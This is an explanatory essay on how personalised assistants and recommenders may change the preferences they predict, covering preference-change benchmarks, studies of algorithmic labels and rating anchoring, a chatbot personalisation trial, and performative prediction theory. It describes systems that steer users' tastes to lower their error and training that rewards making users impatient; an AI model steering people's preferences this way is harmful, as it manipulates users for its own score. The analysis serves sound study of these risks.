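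OpenAI's age prediction can change, so an adult who has been using the ordinary version may be moved to the one for teenagers. OpenAI then emails them to ask that they verify their age. Users can look up their category in the settings. Adults can correct it with a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI stops predicting their age.

This system could, in theory, confirm its own mistakes. An adult placed in the teenage version can no longer discuss some adult topics, and the system uses topics as a signal of age. OpenAI also uses what it learns from deployment to refine the model. But age has two advantages over most categories in a user profile, since treating someone as a teenager doesn't make them younger and a passport can prove their age. No document can show whether someone was "anxious about health" before an assistant began treating them as if they were.

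### An example with two types of user

Suppose a developer knows that an assistant has two equally common types of user. When offered a short and a long answer, the first type picks the short one 80% of the time and the second type 40%. The assistant lets each new user choose twice.

Out of 1,000 new users, 500 belong to each type. About 320 of the first type will pick the short answer both times (80% of 80%), and so will about 80 of the second type (40% of 40%). A user who has picked two short answers therefore has a 0.8 probability (320 out of 400) of belonging to the first type. The assistant starts to give all 400 mostly short answers.

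This is a mistake for 80 of them, who would pick the long answer 60% of the time. Offering the choice again could correct it. One long choice would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.57, and a second to 0.31. But an assistant that serves only the short answer gets no comparison to learn from, and if users rarely complain, it gets little other evidence that could change its estimate.

Suppose one of these 80 people gets used to short answers and, after a few months, picks them 80% of the time. The developer checks the classification by offering ten more choices, and the person picks the short answer eight times. The probability that the classification is right rises from 0.8 to more than 0.99. If the person's preferences had stayed the same, they would typically have picked the short answer four times, and the probability would have dropped to 0.08. The calculation assumes that a person's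 type never changes, so it counts the effect of giving the person short answers as evidence that the first classification was right.

### Changing preferences as something to track

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether personalised assistants detect changes in a user's preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, when she starts to want direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. The model being tested must then choose from five replies, one of which suits her old preference. The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and all 25 chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

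To make the changes realistic, the researchers also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about their planned experiences. An experience counted as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, and 17.5% of experiences met this standard. The survey gives a useful idea of how often everyday preferences change, but it covered planned life events, not an assistant's influence.

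Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, also plan each change before the conversation starts. For example, a simulated user might go from no dietary restrictions to a low-salt diet after a certain session. After the user revised a preference, eight models still acted mainly on the old one in 52% of their replies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, add, delete or change the preferences of 56 simulated users between tasks. In *COPE* (2026), simulated users ask prepared questions and judge the answers by prepared criteria, so they cannot develop new preferences.

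In all of these tests, the assistant has no influence on what the user wants. *HorizonBench* formally defines a user's preferences as depending only on their earlier preferences and any life event since. The assistant could flatter the chief executive for six months without changing what she wants. Test designers have a good reason for this, because they need to know the right answer to grade the model. But the scores can't distinguish an assistant that follows a change from one that would cause the change in real people and then follow it.

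The tests also concentrate on people who have moved away from their old profile. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed how a persona's interest in a category changed over time in 1,554 cases and found that 77% were "reinforced", meaning the user kept returning to the category. It considers these the easiest cases and says an assistant can usually treat such preferences as long-term. Yet a user who asks about symptoms more and more often because the assistant keeps reassuring them would produce the same pattern.

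Letting simulated users change in response to the assistant would not be enough to fix this. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in *PRISM-X*, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgments poorly, and its feedback over a conversation differed from real people's. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) warns that simulated users can be unrealistically patient. A simulated user who grew more anxious with every soothing answer would only reflect its designer's guess about how people react.

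## Do people change when a machine's classification reaches them?

In most experiments on this question, researchers tell people that a machine has worked something out about them, although it hasn't, and then ask how they see themselves or what they would buy. Because the researchers assign the classification at random, they can separate its effects from what people were like beforehand.

### Adverts as labels

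People can take advertising as a judgement of them. In *Behind the label*, Morgan describes how users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat protested because BMW had not sent them an advert. Many found it humiliating that the company had mined their data and then ignored them.

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of adverts that people believed a company had chosen for them because of what they did online. A person who gets such an advert for hiking boots may conclude that the company considers them outdoorsy, which the researchers call an implied social label. Psychologists already knew that explicit labels can affect behaviour. For example, the researchers recount in The Conversation that calling people charitable after a donation made them more likely to give again.

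In one of the studies, 188 students spent ten minutes online, much of it on websites they chose themselves. They all then saw the same advert for an invented restaurant that served "sophisticated" food. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), the researchers told some students that the advert reflected their browsing and others that it reflected their age and gender. The rest got no explanation. The table gives the main averages from all four studies, on scales from 1 to 7, as reported in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*

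| Advert | What people rated | Believed it reflected their behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Likelihood of buying a discount coupon | 4.18 | 3.39 (age and gender), 3.56 (no explanation) |
| Luxury watch | Their own sophistication | 5.15 | 4.36 (not targeted) |
| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green their habits were | 4.71 | 4.44 (not targeted) |
| Hot chocolate, in a version that suited people with little interest in the outdoors | How outdoorsy they were | 2.23 | 3.71 (not targeted) |

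Students who thought the restaurant had picked them for their age and gender were no keener on the coupon than students who got no explanation. So knowing that a company has targeted them makes people keener only if the company also seems to know something about what they personally have done.

The watch study, with 197 people, tested a simpler explanation, that an advert about sophistication might just make people think about sophistication. The researchers had some participants think about it before they saw the advert. These people rated themselves at 4.54, still well below the 5.15 of those who thought the advert was meant for them.

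In the speaker study, people who believed the company had singled them out for the green advert also became more interested in giving money to an environmental charity. The difference in self-image was small, at 0.27 points, but an effect that extended beyond the advertised product could mislead a developer. If a recommender had classified someone as environmentally conscious, and that person later chose green products it had never promoted, the developer would probably take this as independent evidence that the label was right.

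### Labels that fit

In the hot chocolate study, researchers first asked 269 adults how interested they were in outdoor pursuits, then showed them an advert that linked the drink either to the outdoors or to staying in. Outdoor types who thought the outdoor advert reflected their behaviour rated themselves the most outdoorsy, at 6.32. The same advert had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Among people with little interest who saw the advert that suited them, presumably the indoor one, those who thought it reflected their behaviour rated themselves 1.48 points less outdoorsy than those who didn't, by far the largest difference in the table.

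Summers and colleagues present it as good news that a label has to fit the person to work, since someone who only searches for fast food won't start to feel like a gourmet because of one advert. This is less reassuring if the concern is a feedback loop, because the labels that worked moved people further in the direction they already leaned. If two groups leaned in different directions, such labels would move them further apart and then describe them better than before. If the health-anxious user already tended to worry, the assistant's note would be a label of this kind.

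People may also persuade themselves that a classification fits them. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, cites two interview studies in which people looked at what Google or Facebook had inferred about them for advertising. When an inference surprised them, they often assumed that something they had done online explained it, even if they couldn't remember doing it.

The other condition is that people know they are being targeted, because they change in response to what they infer from it. Companies mark some targeted adverts with a small blue triangle called the AdChoices icon, but according to Ohio State University, surveys suggest that few people know what it means. The need for awareness is also a problem for companies that let users inspect their profiles, because users have to see a profile to correct it, and seeing it may lead them to believe it.

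### Unwelcome labels

French (2018), in *Algorithmic mirrors*, tested labels with more at stake than compliments like "sophisticated" and "green". The study gave 117 women a career recommendation supposedly based on their Facebook activity. Some received a stereotypically feminine career, such as nurse or librarian, and others a masculine one, such as lawyer or chief executive. The women given feminine careers then rated themselves lower on masculinity, leadership ability and self-confidence than those given masculine careers. Because French compared the two groups with each other, it is unclear whether the feminine recommendations lowered women's confidence, the masculine ones raised it, or both.

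Among the women who were recommended a masculine career, those who thought the recommendation reflected something about themselves reported more leadership ability than those who attributed it to outside causes. This fits what Summers and colleagues found, but women who already saw themselves as leaders may have found the recommendation easier to believe. Women were also more likely to think that a recommendation reflected who they were if they used Facebook more actively or considered the system objective. This suggests that an assistant people consult every day and regard as neutral could be quite persuasive when it labels them.

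Petro tested an insulting advert. The 120 students in the study sent in their Instagram data, which the researchers deleted at once. Most later saw one of two adverts for online fitness classes. One addressed the reader as someone who already worked out, and the insulting one said to "put the chips down and get off the couch". Petro told some of these students that an algorithm had matched the adverts to their data, and others that the system had failed and was choosing adverts at random. A further group saw no adverts. Each group had about two dozen students.

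Students who saw the insulting version of the advert rated their own appearance at 2.01 on a four-point scale if they thought the algorithm had chosen it for them, and 2.62 if they thought it was random. With the flattering version, what they thought made almost no difference. Students who saw no advert averaged 2.35, and none of the other groups differed reliably from them. The gap with the insulting version could therefore come partly from students who felt unusually good about themselves when they thought the insult was not aimed at them.

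The students also seem to have resisted the insult. Those who saw the flattering version rated it as more personalised if Petro had told them it was personalised. Being told this made no reliable difference to ratings of the insulting version, which were slightly lower among those who were told. Petro suggests that people may protect their self-image by treating an unflattering advert as a malfunction. Summers and colleagues also expected unflattering labels to have a different effect. The trade magazine B&T quotes them as saying that negative labels had little effect in earlier research.

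Some people turn away from personalisation. McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* reports marketing professor Wayne Hoyer's finding that people are less likely to buy when personalised adverts feel too intrusive. A system that trains on clicks and purchases could learn from this response, so people who reject their labels may weaken the feedback loop even if they never complain.

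### Ratings that move towards predictions

The advert studies measured what people thought of themselves, which a recommender system never receives as data. Some older experiments measured the ratings that such a system learns from. Many recommenders show the user a predicted rating for a film, such as four stars, before the user rates it. That prediction is about the user's taste as well as the film.

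Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, ran experiments on the film recommendation site MovieLens. When users rated a film again without seeing a prediction, they mostly gave it the same rating as before. When the site showed a prediction, their ratings moved towards it, even when it was inaccurate. Users could tell when a system manipulated its predictions, though, and Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* adds that they lost trust in such systems over time.

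Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the site predicts four and the viewer settles on three and a half. The prediction now appears to be off by half a star instead of a whole one. If the site's developer retrains the model on this rating, the model learns a taste that the viewer didn't have before seeing the prediction. Cosley and colleagues were concerned that this could also harm other people, because recommenders use one person's ratings to advise others.

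Poor memory can't fully explain why the predictions influenced people's ratings. People who were unsure what they had thought of a film they saw long ago may have used the prediction as a hint. But in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013), people rated television programmes straight after watching them, and the displayed predictions still influenced their ratings. According to a later paper from the same group, *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, recommendations also affect economic behaviour.

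It is harder to say whether people liked the programmes more. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays of a prediction influenced ratings less than numbers did, although no display removed the effect. Part of the influence came from using the same kind of scale for the prediction and the rating. Someone who sees a 4 and enters a 4 may have copied the number without enjoying the programme any more. The researchers concluded that other mechanisms also contributed. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a prediction can change the feedback a system receives, but weaker evidence that it can change what people want.

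### A week of someone else's adverts

A label that appears once is very different from a profile that affects how a system treats someone every day. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying the second case in *Sociotechnical Audits*. They used a browser extension to record the adverts that 244 people received for a week. They then paired the participants at random and, for another week, showed each person the adverts meant for their partner, so that each was in effect treated according to a stranger's profile.

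People preferred the adverts meant for them, rating their interest in these at 3.72 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.93 for the swapped ones. Yet after the week, their interest in their partner's adverts was 16.9% higher than before, and they felt those adverts represented them 17.7% better. If the change was real, treating people according to someone else's profile can be enough to make them more like it.

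The evidence for this is thin. In the researchers' overall statistical model, the two weeks differed only in how many adverts people recognised, not in how interested or represented they felt. The rise appeared in follow-up comparisons. Everyone had their adverts swapped, so the study also had no control group to show how ratings would have changed without the swap.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

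*Tailored to you*, the trial by Google DeepMind, did have a comparison group without a profile. Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, life events, habits and hobbies. On each of the next five days, they talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about relationships, for example about setting boundaries or showing affection. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three versions:

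- The control version knew nothing about the person and remembered nothing from one day to the next.
- The survey version received a written profile, which a language model had put together from the person's questionnaire.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated every night.

In the trial, 992 people finished and passed the attention checks. Those with a survey or memory version found their chatbot much more personalised, so the profiles reached them in some form.

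Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Closeness over the trial averaged 4.22 with the survey version, 4.18 with the memory version and 4.16 with no profile, which is not a meaningful difference. The profiles also didn't affect self-efficacy, people's general confidence in their ability to cope. In a separate task about unusual uses for a household object, people with profiles accepted no more of the AI's impossible suggestions than people without them.

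*Tailored to you* attributes the shared changes mainly to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out that answering the same questions every day, or moving on to a new topic, contributed to the rise. After the trial, people in all groups also found it much more acceptable to share intimate information with AI, and the same problem applies to this change. They found it more acceptable to seek advice from chatbots too, but the two groups with personalised versions ended up slightly less accepting of this than the control group.

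After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, by 0.39 points with the survey version and 0.34 with the memory version. The memory version had no memories yet, but it had the same instructions on how to personalise its answers as the survey version, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the memory group's result. Since the two effects were nearly the same size, the instructions could explain much of the survey result as well. The researchers also suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may come across as presumptuous, but that can't explain the result for the memory version. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had shrunk by about half.

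The researchers also counted the personal details in people's messages. The number rose faster with the memory version, even though people did not say that they were opening up more. This difference is more relevant to the loop, because a profile that leads people to reveal more about themselves would give the system more material for the profile. The result was exploratory and was not corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

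The other difference survived such a correction, the only effect of a profile in the planned analyses to do so. After five days, people with the survey version were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the control group. Comfort with asking other people for advice had fallen with the control and memory versions but held steady with the survey version. The researchers tentatively suggest that a chatbot with a file on someone feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. If they are right, the type of profile could affect whom people want to turn to, which is close to a preference, although in this case the profile seems to have prevented a change.

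The trial left out inferred notes, so it provides little evidence about labels like "anxious about health". The researchers had also noticed in a pilot that the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they told all versions to avoid this. That was sensible, but it means the trial tested a fairly restrained assistant. The chatbot also wasn't retrained on participants' reactions, so it couldn't learn which treatment they rewarded.

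Other experiments with profiles have had mixed results. In the four-week British experiment by Kirk and colleagues, giving the AI access to earlier chats did not make it more engaging or affect people's social and emotional health, but did lead them to see it more as a friend than a tool. *Tailored to you* also cites two studies of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising political arguments had only a small effect compared with other changes to the model or its prompts. Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive and affected how much people were willing to pay or donate.

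### From self-image to lasting preferences

The loop requires people to want something different for long enough that it shows in their later feedback. A change in self-image may not change what someone wants. A woman who feels less like a leader after a career recommendation may still want to be a chief executive. Interest in a product or a charity is closer to a preference, but people in the advert studies expressed that interest soon after receiving the label, when they may only have wanted to act in line with the label.

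Petro describes how a brief change might become a lasting one. Psychologists distinguish a stable core self-image from a working self-image, which shifts with the situation. A single advert probably affects only the working one. But if similar messages keep arriving, that self-image may come to mind more easily, until even a neutral message triggers it. Similarly, months of careful answers about symptoms could make "someone with fragile health" the user's usual view of themselves. This is plausible, but Petro's students saw only one fitness advert.

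There is reasonable evidence that a label can briefly change how people see themselves if they know about it and find it believable, and good evidence that a displayed prediction changes the ratings people give. It is plausible but not established that a stored profile changes what someone wants over months. The DeepMind trial found little sign of this, but it lasted five days and used a restrained chatbot, so it could easily have missed a slow change.

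## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A system's predictions might change what people want, and its developer might keep retraining it on the results. Economists worried about a version of this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people who believe a forecast act on it and so change the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can still come true after people react to it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) explains the argument with a drawing of a square, with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. On the diagonal, the outcome equals the prediction. Any unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right must touch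 that diagonal. So if outcomes respond to predictions without sudden jumps, at least one prediction will come true even after everyone has heard it.

A developer can't learn from this how to find that prediction or whether it would be a good one to make. Perdomo and colleagues studied both questions for machine learning.

### A worked example

Suppose a streaming service tells the members of some group what share of them like a certain kind of film. If it published nothing, 30% would like these films. But people are curious about what others enjoy, so the published number affects their taste. When the service publishes a share θ, the true share becomes 0.3 + 0.5θ. For example, publishing 0.4 leads to a true share of 0.5.

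Perdomo and colleagues define a "distribution map", written D(θ), which describes the data people would produce in response to each model θ that a developer could deploy. Here θ is a single number, and D(θ) is a group in which a share of 0.3 + 0.5θ likes the films. In a real system, θ is a long list of parameters, and the data include many facts about each person.

The developer first publishes 0.3, based on a survey from before the launch. The true share then rises to 0.45, 15 percentage points above the prediction. The developer retrains on the new data and publishes 0.45, which raises the share to 0.525. The next rounds give 0.5625 and about 0.58, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6. Once the service publishes 0.6, the true share is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so further retraining leaves the prediction unchanged.

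The model is now perfectly calibrated, meaning that the share it predicts matches the actual share. It has also doubled the number of people who like these films. An analyst who saw only the latest data could not tell that the share was originally 30%.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. In symbols, θ* is stable if

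θ* = the θ with the lowest expected error on D(θ*)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces:

θ* = the θ with the lowest expected error on D(θ)

To check whether the model now in use is stable, a developer compares all models on the data people produce in response to the current one. To check whether it is optimal, the developer has to test each model on the data people would produce in response to that model. The error in this second test, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk, can more plainly be called "deployed error".

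In the example, count a person who likes the films as 1 and a person who doesn't as 0, and measure error by the squared difference from θ. If a share p like the films, the expected error is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ². Putting 0.3 + 0.5θ in place of p makes the squared terms cancel, which leaves

deployed error = 0.3 − 0.1θ

| Published share | True share afterwards | Difference | Deployed error |
|---|---|---|---|
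| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1 (optimal) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The error keeps falling until θ reaches 1. The optimal model therefore predicts that everyone likes the films, which makes 80% of people like them. This prediction is 20 points too high, but the model's error is still lower than that of the perfectly calibrated model.

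This happens because a yes-or-no answer is hardest to predict when opinion is evenly split. With 60% in favour, even a correct percentage leaves an error of 0.24, because it doesn't identify which individuals like the films. With 80% in favour, that unavoidable error falls to 0.16 and the exaggeration adds only 0.04, for a total of 0.20. A developer who minimises deployed error therefore benefits from making people more alike.

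The error is the same whichever way the prediction pushes people. Suppose the true share were 0.1 + 0.8θ. Publishing 0 would leave 10% liking the films and publishing 1 would produce 90%, both with an error of 0.1. Ordinary retraining would settle at 0.5, with an error of 0.25, the highest that any published number could give. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves more generally that a stable model can have the highest deployed error of all, even if the error measure is well behaved.

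The gain from exaggeration depends on what the service predicts. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows for a simple regression problem that retraining finds the optimal model if deployment only shifts the average outcome. If deployment also changes how much outcomes vary, the retrained model can differ from the optimal one. For example, if a service predicted minutes of viewing, and its predictions raised everyone's minutes by the same amount, exaggerating would not reduce its squared error. With yes-or-no preferences, a change in the average also changes the variation, unless the two shares swap, as when "yes" goes from 40% to 60%.

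### Two kinds of people

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a coin whose bias depends on a two-valued feature and on the published score. If the two values represent two groups of people, their formulas show what can happen when a system sorts its users.

Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other like the films when the service predicts 50% for both. Each ten-point move in a group's prediction away from 50% shifts its true share three points in the same direction. Retraining settles at predictions of about 64% and 36%. The optimal model predicts 75% and 25%, which shifts the true shares to 67.5% and 32.5%.

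So retraining alone widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to almost 29, and minimising deployed error widens it to 35. In both cases, group membership predicts people's tastes better than it did at the start.

### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions, each with a number attached:

- The error is strongly convex in the model's parameters. Plotted against θ, it forms a bowl whose slope rises by at least γ for every unit that θ moves.
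- The error is smooth. If a data point changes by one unit, the slope of the bowl changes by at most β. (The original theorem asks for the same limit when θ changes.)
- The distribution map has limited sensitivity. If θ changes by one unit, the data change by at most ε. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

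If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their error curves differ by at most βεd. Since each slope rises by at least γ per unit, the lowest points of the two curves are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining moves each model to the lowest point of its curve, so each round multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the models get closer every round and end up in the same place wherever they started. For the films, squared error gives γ = 2 and β = 2, and the response gives ε = 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, which is why the distance to 0.6 halved each time.

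Each of the conditions is necessary. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the graph of the error is a straight line instead of a bowl-shaped curve. The best model is then always at one end of the permitted range, and a slight change in the data can move it to the other end. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people respond.

They also prove that a stable model and an optimal one can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the error can change when a data point changes by one unit. Moving a distance d away from the stable model raises the error on the current data by at least γd²/2. The resulting change in people can lower the error by at most Lεd. When d is greater than 2Lε/γ, the increase is larger than the reduction, so no model that far away can be optimal.

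In the example L is 1, so the limit is 0.5, and the actual distance between 0.6 and 1 is 0.4. The limit guarantees only that the best published share lies between 0.1 and 1, which barely narrows the range. Miller and colleagues point out that the limit can even be as wide as the whole range of possible models.

It is more useful when people respond weakly. If the true share were 0.3 + 0.2θ, the stable model would publish 0.375 and the optimal one 0.333. The optimal figure is lower this time because, when fewer than half of people like the films, people become more predictable as that share falls. Miller and colleagues show that, under an additional condition on the data, the deployed error keeps its bowl shape as long as ε is no more than γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. The original example is exactly at this threshold, which is why its deployed error is a straight line.

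### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the deployed error into two parts. A developer can lower it by learning, which means fitting the current data better, or by steering, which means changing the data into something easier to fit. Moving the prediction from 0.6 to 1 would raise the error from 0.24 to 0.40 on the current data, where 60% like the films. But deployment raises that share to 80%, which brings the error down to 0.20. Steering therefore lowers the error by 0.20, more than the 0.16 added by the worse fit.

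Ordinary retraining only learns, and in the example it doubles the audience for the films as a side effect, although the developer never selects a model for its influence on people. To steer, the developer must compare the errors that models make once deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* stresses that finding the optimum this way is hard, because it means exploring how people respond to every possible model.

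However, a developer can select for influence to some degree without meaning to. Companies often give two versions of a system to different users and keep the one with better results. If the trial lasts long enough for people to respond, it measures each version on the data that version produces. A streaming service that tested 0.6 against 0.7 this way would find 0.7 slightly more accurate and would have no reason to suspect that it had selected for influence.

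Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe performative power, a measure of how far a firm can steer people. It is the average distance the firm could shift people's data by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model, the ability to personalise predictions increases this power, and competition between two interchangeable services removes it. The people in that model adjust their data strategically, so the result doesn't show that competition would protect their preferences.

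### When the predicted thing is a preference

Most examples in this literature have a standard of success that is separate from the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* discusses models that estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. The prediction was accurate, but the result was a failure because the goal was to keep the patient alive.

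A preference is both what a service predicts and the standard by which people judge the service. The streaming company wants to know who likes the films so that it can recommend them to those people. Whether 30%, 60% or 80% like them, it can satisfy that group and offer the rest something else. Low error shows that the company knows what people like now, but not that they are well served, because the company helped to produce the tastes it is satisfying. In the same way, the assistant's note about the health-anxious user can be accurate without showing that the user is well served.

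Stricter checks of accuracy don't solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) considers multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within many subgroups as well as overall. Perdomo proves that a developer can always achieve it efficiently, however people respond to the predictions. But he also constructs a case in which a model passes essentially all such tests and has the largest possible error once deployed. The true probability in this case is always one point closer to 50% than the published one, except at exactly 50%, where it is 51%. A model that switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, yet it predicts individuals no better than a coin toss. If it published 0% or 100% instead, its predictions would be right 99% of the time. Perdomo observes that data from a well-calibrated model can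 make the model look like a great predictor that has no influence on outcomes.

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) criticise the aim of making predictions that come true. They discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had always sent these patients straight to intensive care. If doctors used the ratings to decide whom to admit, they would send home asthmatics, more of whom would then die. Doctors would at least notice this error. A modeller could instead make the ratings accurate by giving asthmatics a middling risk, which would lead to middling care and the middling results predicted. Like Laimann on stabilising loops, Zezulka and Genin regard self-fulfilling errors as the more insidious kind.

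They propose predicting what would happen under each available action. The streaming service would then have two figures, 30% if it publishes nothing and 60% if it publishes its stable estimate. This is much more informative than one calibrated number, but it does not settle which of the two tastes the service should cater to.

The people the company observes may also differ from those it doesn't. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect an app's existing users, all its potential users, or both. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A company that judged from its existing users would then be confident about tastes that most other people were moving away from.

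### What survives repeated retraining

The stable share of 0.6 depends on two numbers, the 0.3 that people would like anyway and the 0.5 that measures their response to the prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) builds a general theory on this division. In it, the outcome is a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus a feedback coefficient times the prediction. If the coefficient is between 0 and 1, retraining settles at the signal divided by (1 − coefficient), which in the example is 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

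The new results concern strong feedback, which the original theorem excludes. Suppose people would watch a video for three minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds a minute and a half because the platform displays the video more prominently. With repeated retraining, the prediction goes from 3 to 7.5 to 14.25 minutes and keeps growing. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. Developers normally use such penalties, called regularisation, to improve a model's accuracy on new data. With a penalty weight of 3, each new prediction is a quarter of the observed viewing time, and predictions settle at 1.2 minutes. For a video that people would watch for six minutes without promotion, they settle at 2.4.

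These predictions are far too low, since people would watch the first video for 4.8 minutes, but they still put the better video first. If the platform needs only a ranking, it can rescale its predictions after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the signal under positive feedback of any strength. He concludes that even if clicks were 90% the effect of the platform's display and 10% the quality of the item, retraining would eventually settle on quality.

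This is a reason to doubt the most pessimistic accounts of feedback loops, but it is less reassuring about preferences, because how much people want of each thing can change greatly even if their ranking stays the same. For example, someone who has always preferred reassurance to a short answer may come to want ten times as much reassurance.

The ranking is sure to stay the same only if feedback is equally strong for every option. Hardt also gives a formula for unequal feedback, which allows the ranking to reverse. Suppose 30% of people like comedies and 20% like thrillers, with feedback of 0.2 for comedies and 0.6 for thrillers. The stable shares are 37.5% for comedies and 50% for thrillers. Some tastes are probably easier to influence than others, so retraining can move a more easily influenced taste ahead of one that was initially more popular.

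Hardt's theory also suggests that a developer could recover the original taste from old models. The first three published shares were 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The second increase is half the first, so the feedback must be 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 × 0.3 from 0.45 gives the original 0.3. This works only if the signal and the feedback stay constant. Hardt allows both to change over time and shows that retraining can still follow them. But if months of use have changed the signal, retraining will follow the changed signal.

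### Jumps, reversals and memory

The basic theory assumes that the distribution map is fixed, so that deploying the same model in March and in October produces the same data. A new fashion or a rival service would break this assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defend the simplification because it isolates the model as a cause of change.

The map must also be smooth, and many responses aren't. School counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set figure, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help. Perdomo showed in 2025 that smoothness isn't needed if each prediction comes from a randomly chosen past model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a similar form of retraining reaches stability with no assumptions about the map. Both results make stability easier to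 reach, but a stable model may still be a poor one. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* adds that ordinary retraining on a limited sample of data can converge slowly or not at all.

Some predictions make themselves false. When a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet road, the road becomes busy. Preferences can do the same if people lose interest in whatever seems popular. Suppose that publishing a predicted share of θ makes the true share 1 − θ. Publishing 0.3 would produce 0.7, and publishing 0.7 would produce 0.3 again. A stable model exists at 0.5, but retraining from 0.3 never reaches it. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence here because it requires ε to be smaller than γ/β, and the two are equal. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which everyone's answer flips when the prediction crosses one half. Retraining then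 alternates between 1 and 0, and no single stable model exists. Both cases are counterparts of Hacking's destabilising loops.

For preferences, the most important assumption in the basic theory is that people have no memory, so they respond to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. If the streaming service went back to publishing 0, the share who like the films would drop to 30% at once, even after years at 60%. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. They find conditions under which retraining still converges, and they allow for groups that respond at different speeds.

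Now suppose the true share also depends on its previous value, moving only halfway towards 0.3 + 0.5θ in each round. Retraining still ends at 0.6, but the first round raises the share from 0.3 to 0.375 instead of 0.45. A trial that stopped there would detect only a quarter of the eventual change. If the service then withdrew its predictions, the share might return to 0.3 just as slowly, or stay higher because people had formed a habit.

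The original 30% also comes from outside the theory. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues compares deployed models with each other and doesn't cover the case where nobody deploys one. The framework therefore can't define the effect of deployment itself, which the no-AI baseline requires. The example assumes that publishing 0 has the same result as publishing nothing, but telling people that nobody likes a film could put some of them off it.

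## When does training reward a system for changing what people want?

A system can change what people want without the change raising its score. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, fast videos, and leaves its users with less patience for anything long. If the same videos would have scored just as well with users whose patience never changed, the lost patience is a side effect. But if impatient users are easier to please, and the developer trains the recommender on results over several months, then making people impatient raises the score, and training will tend to reinforce that behaviour.

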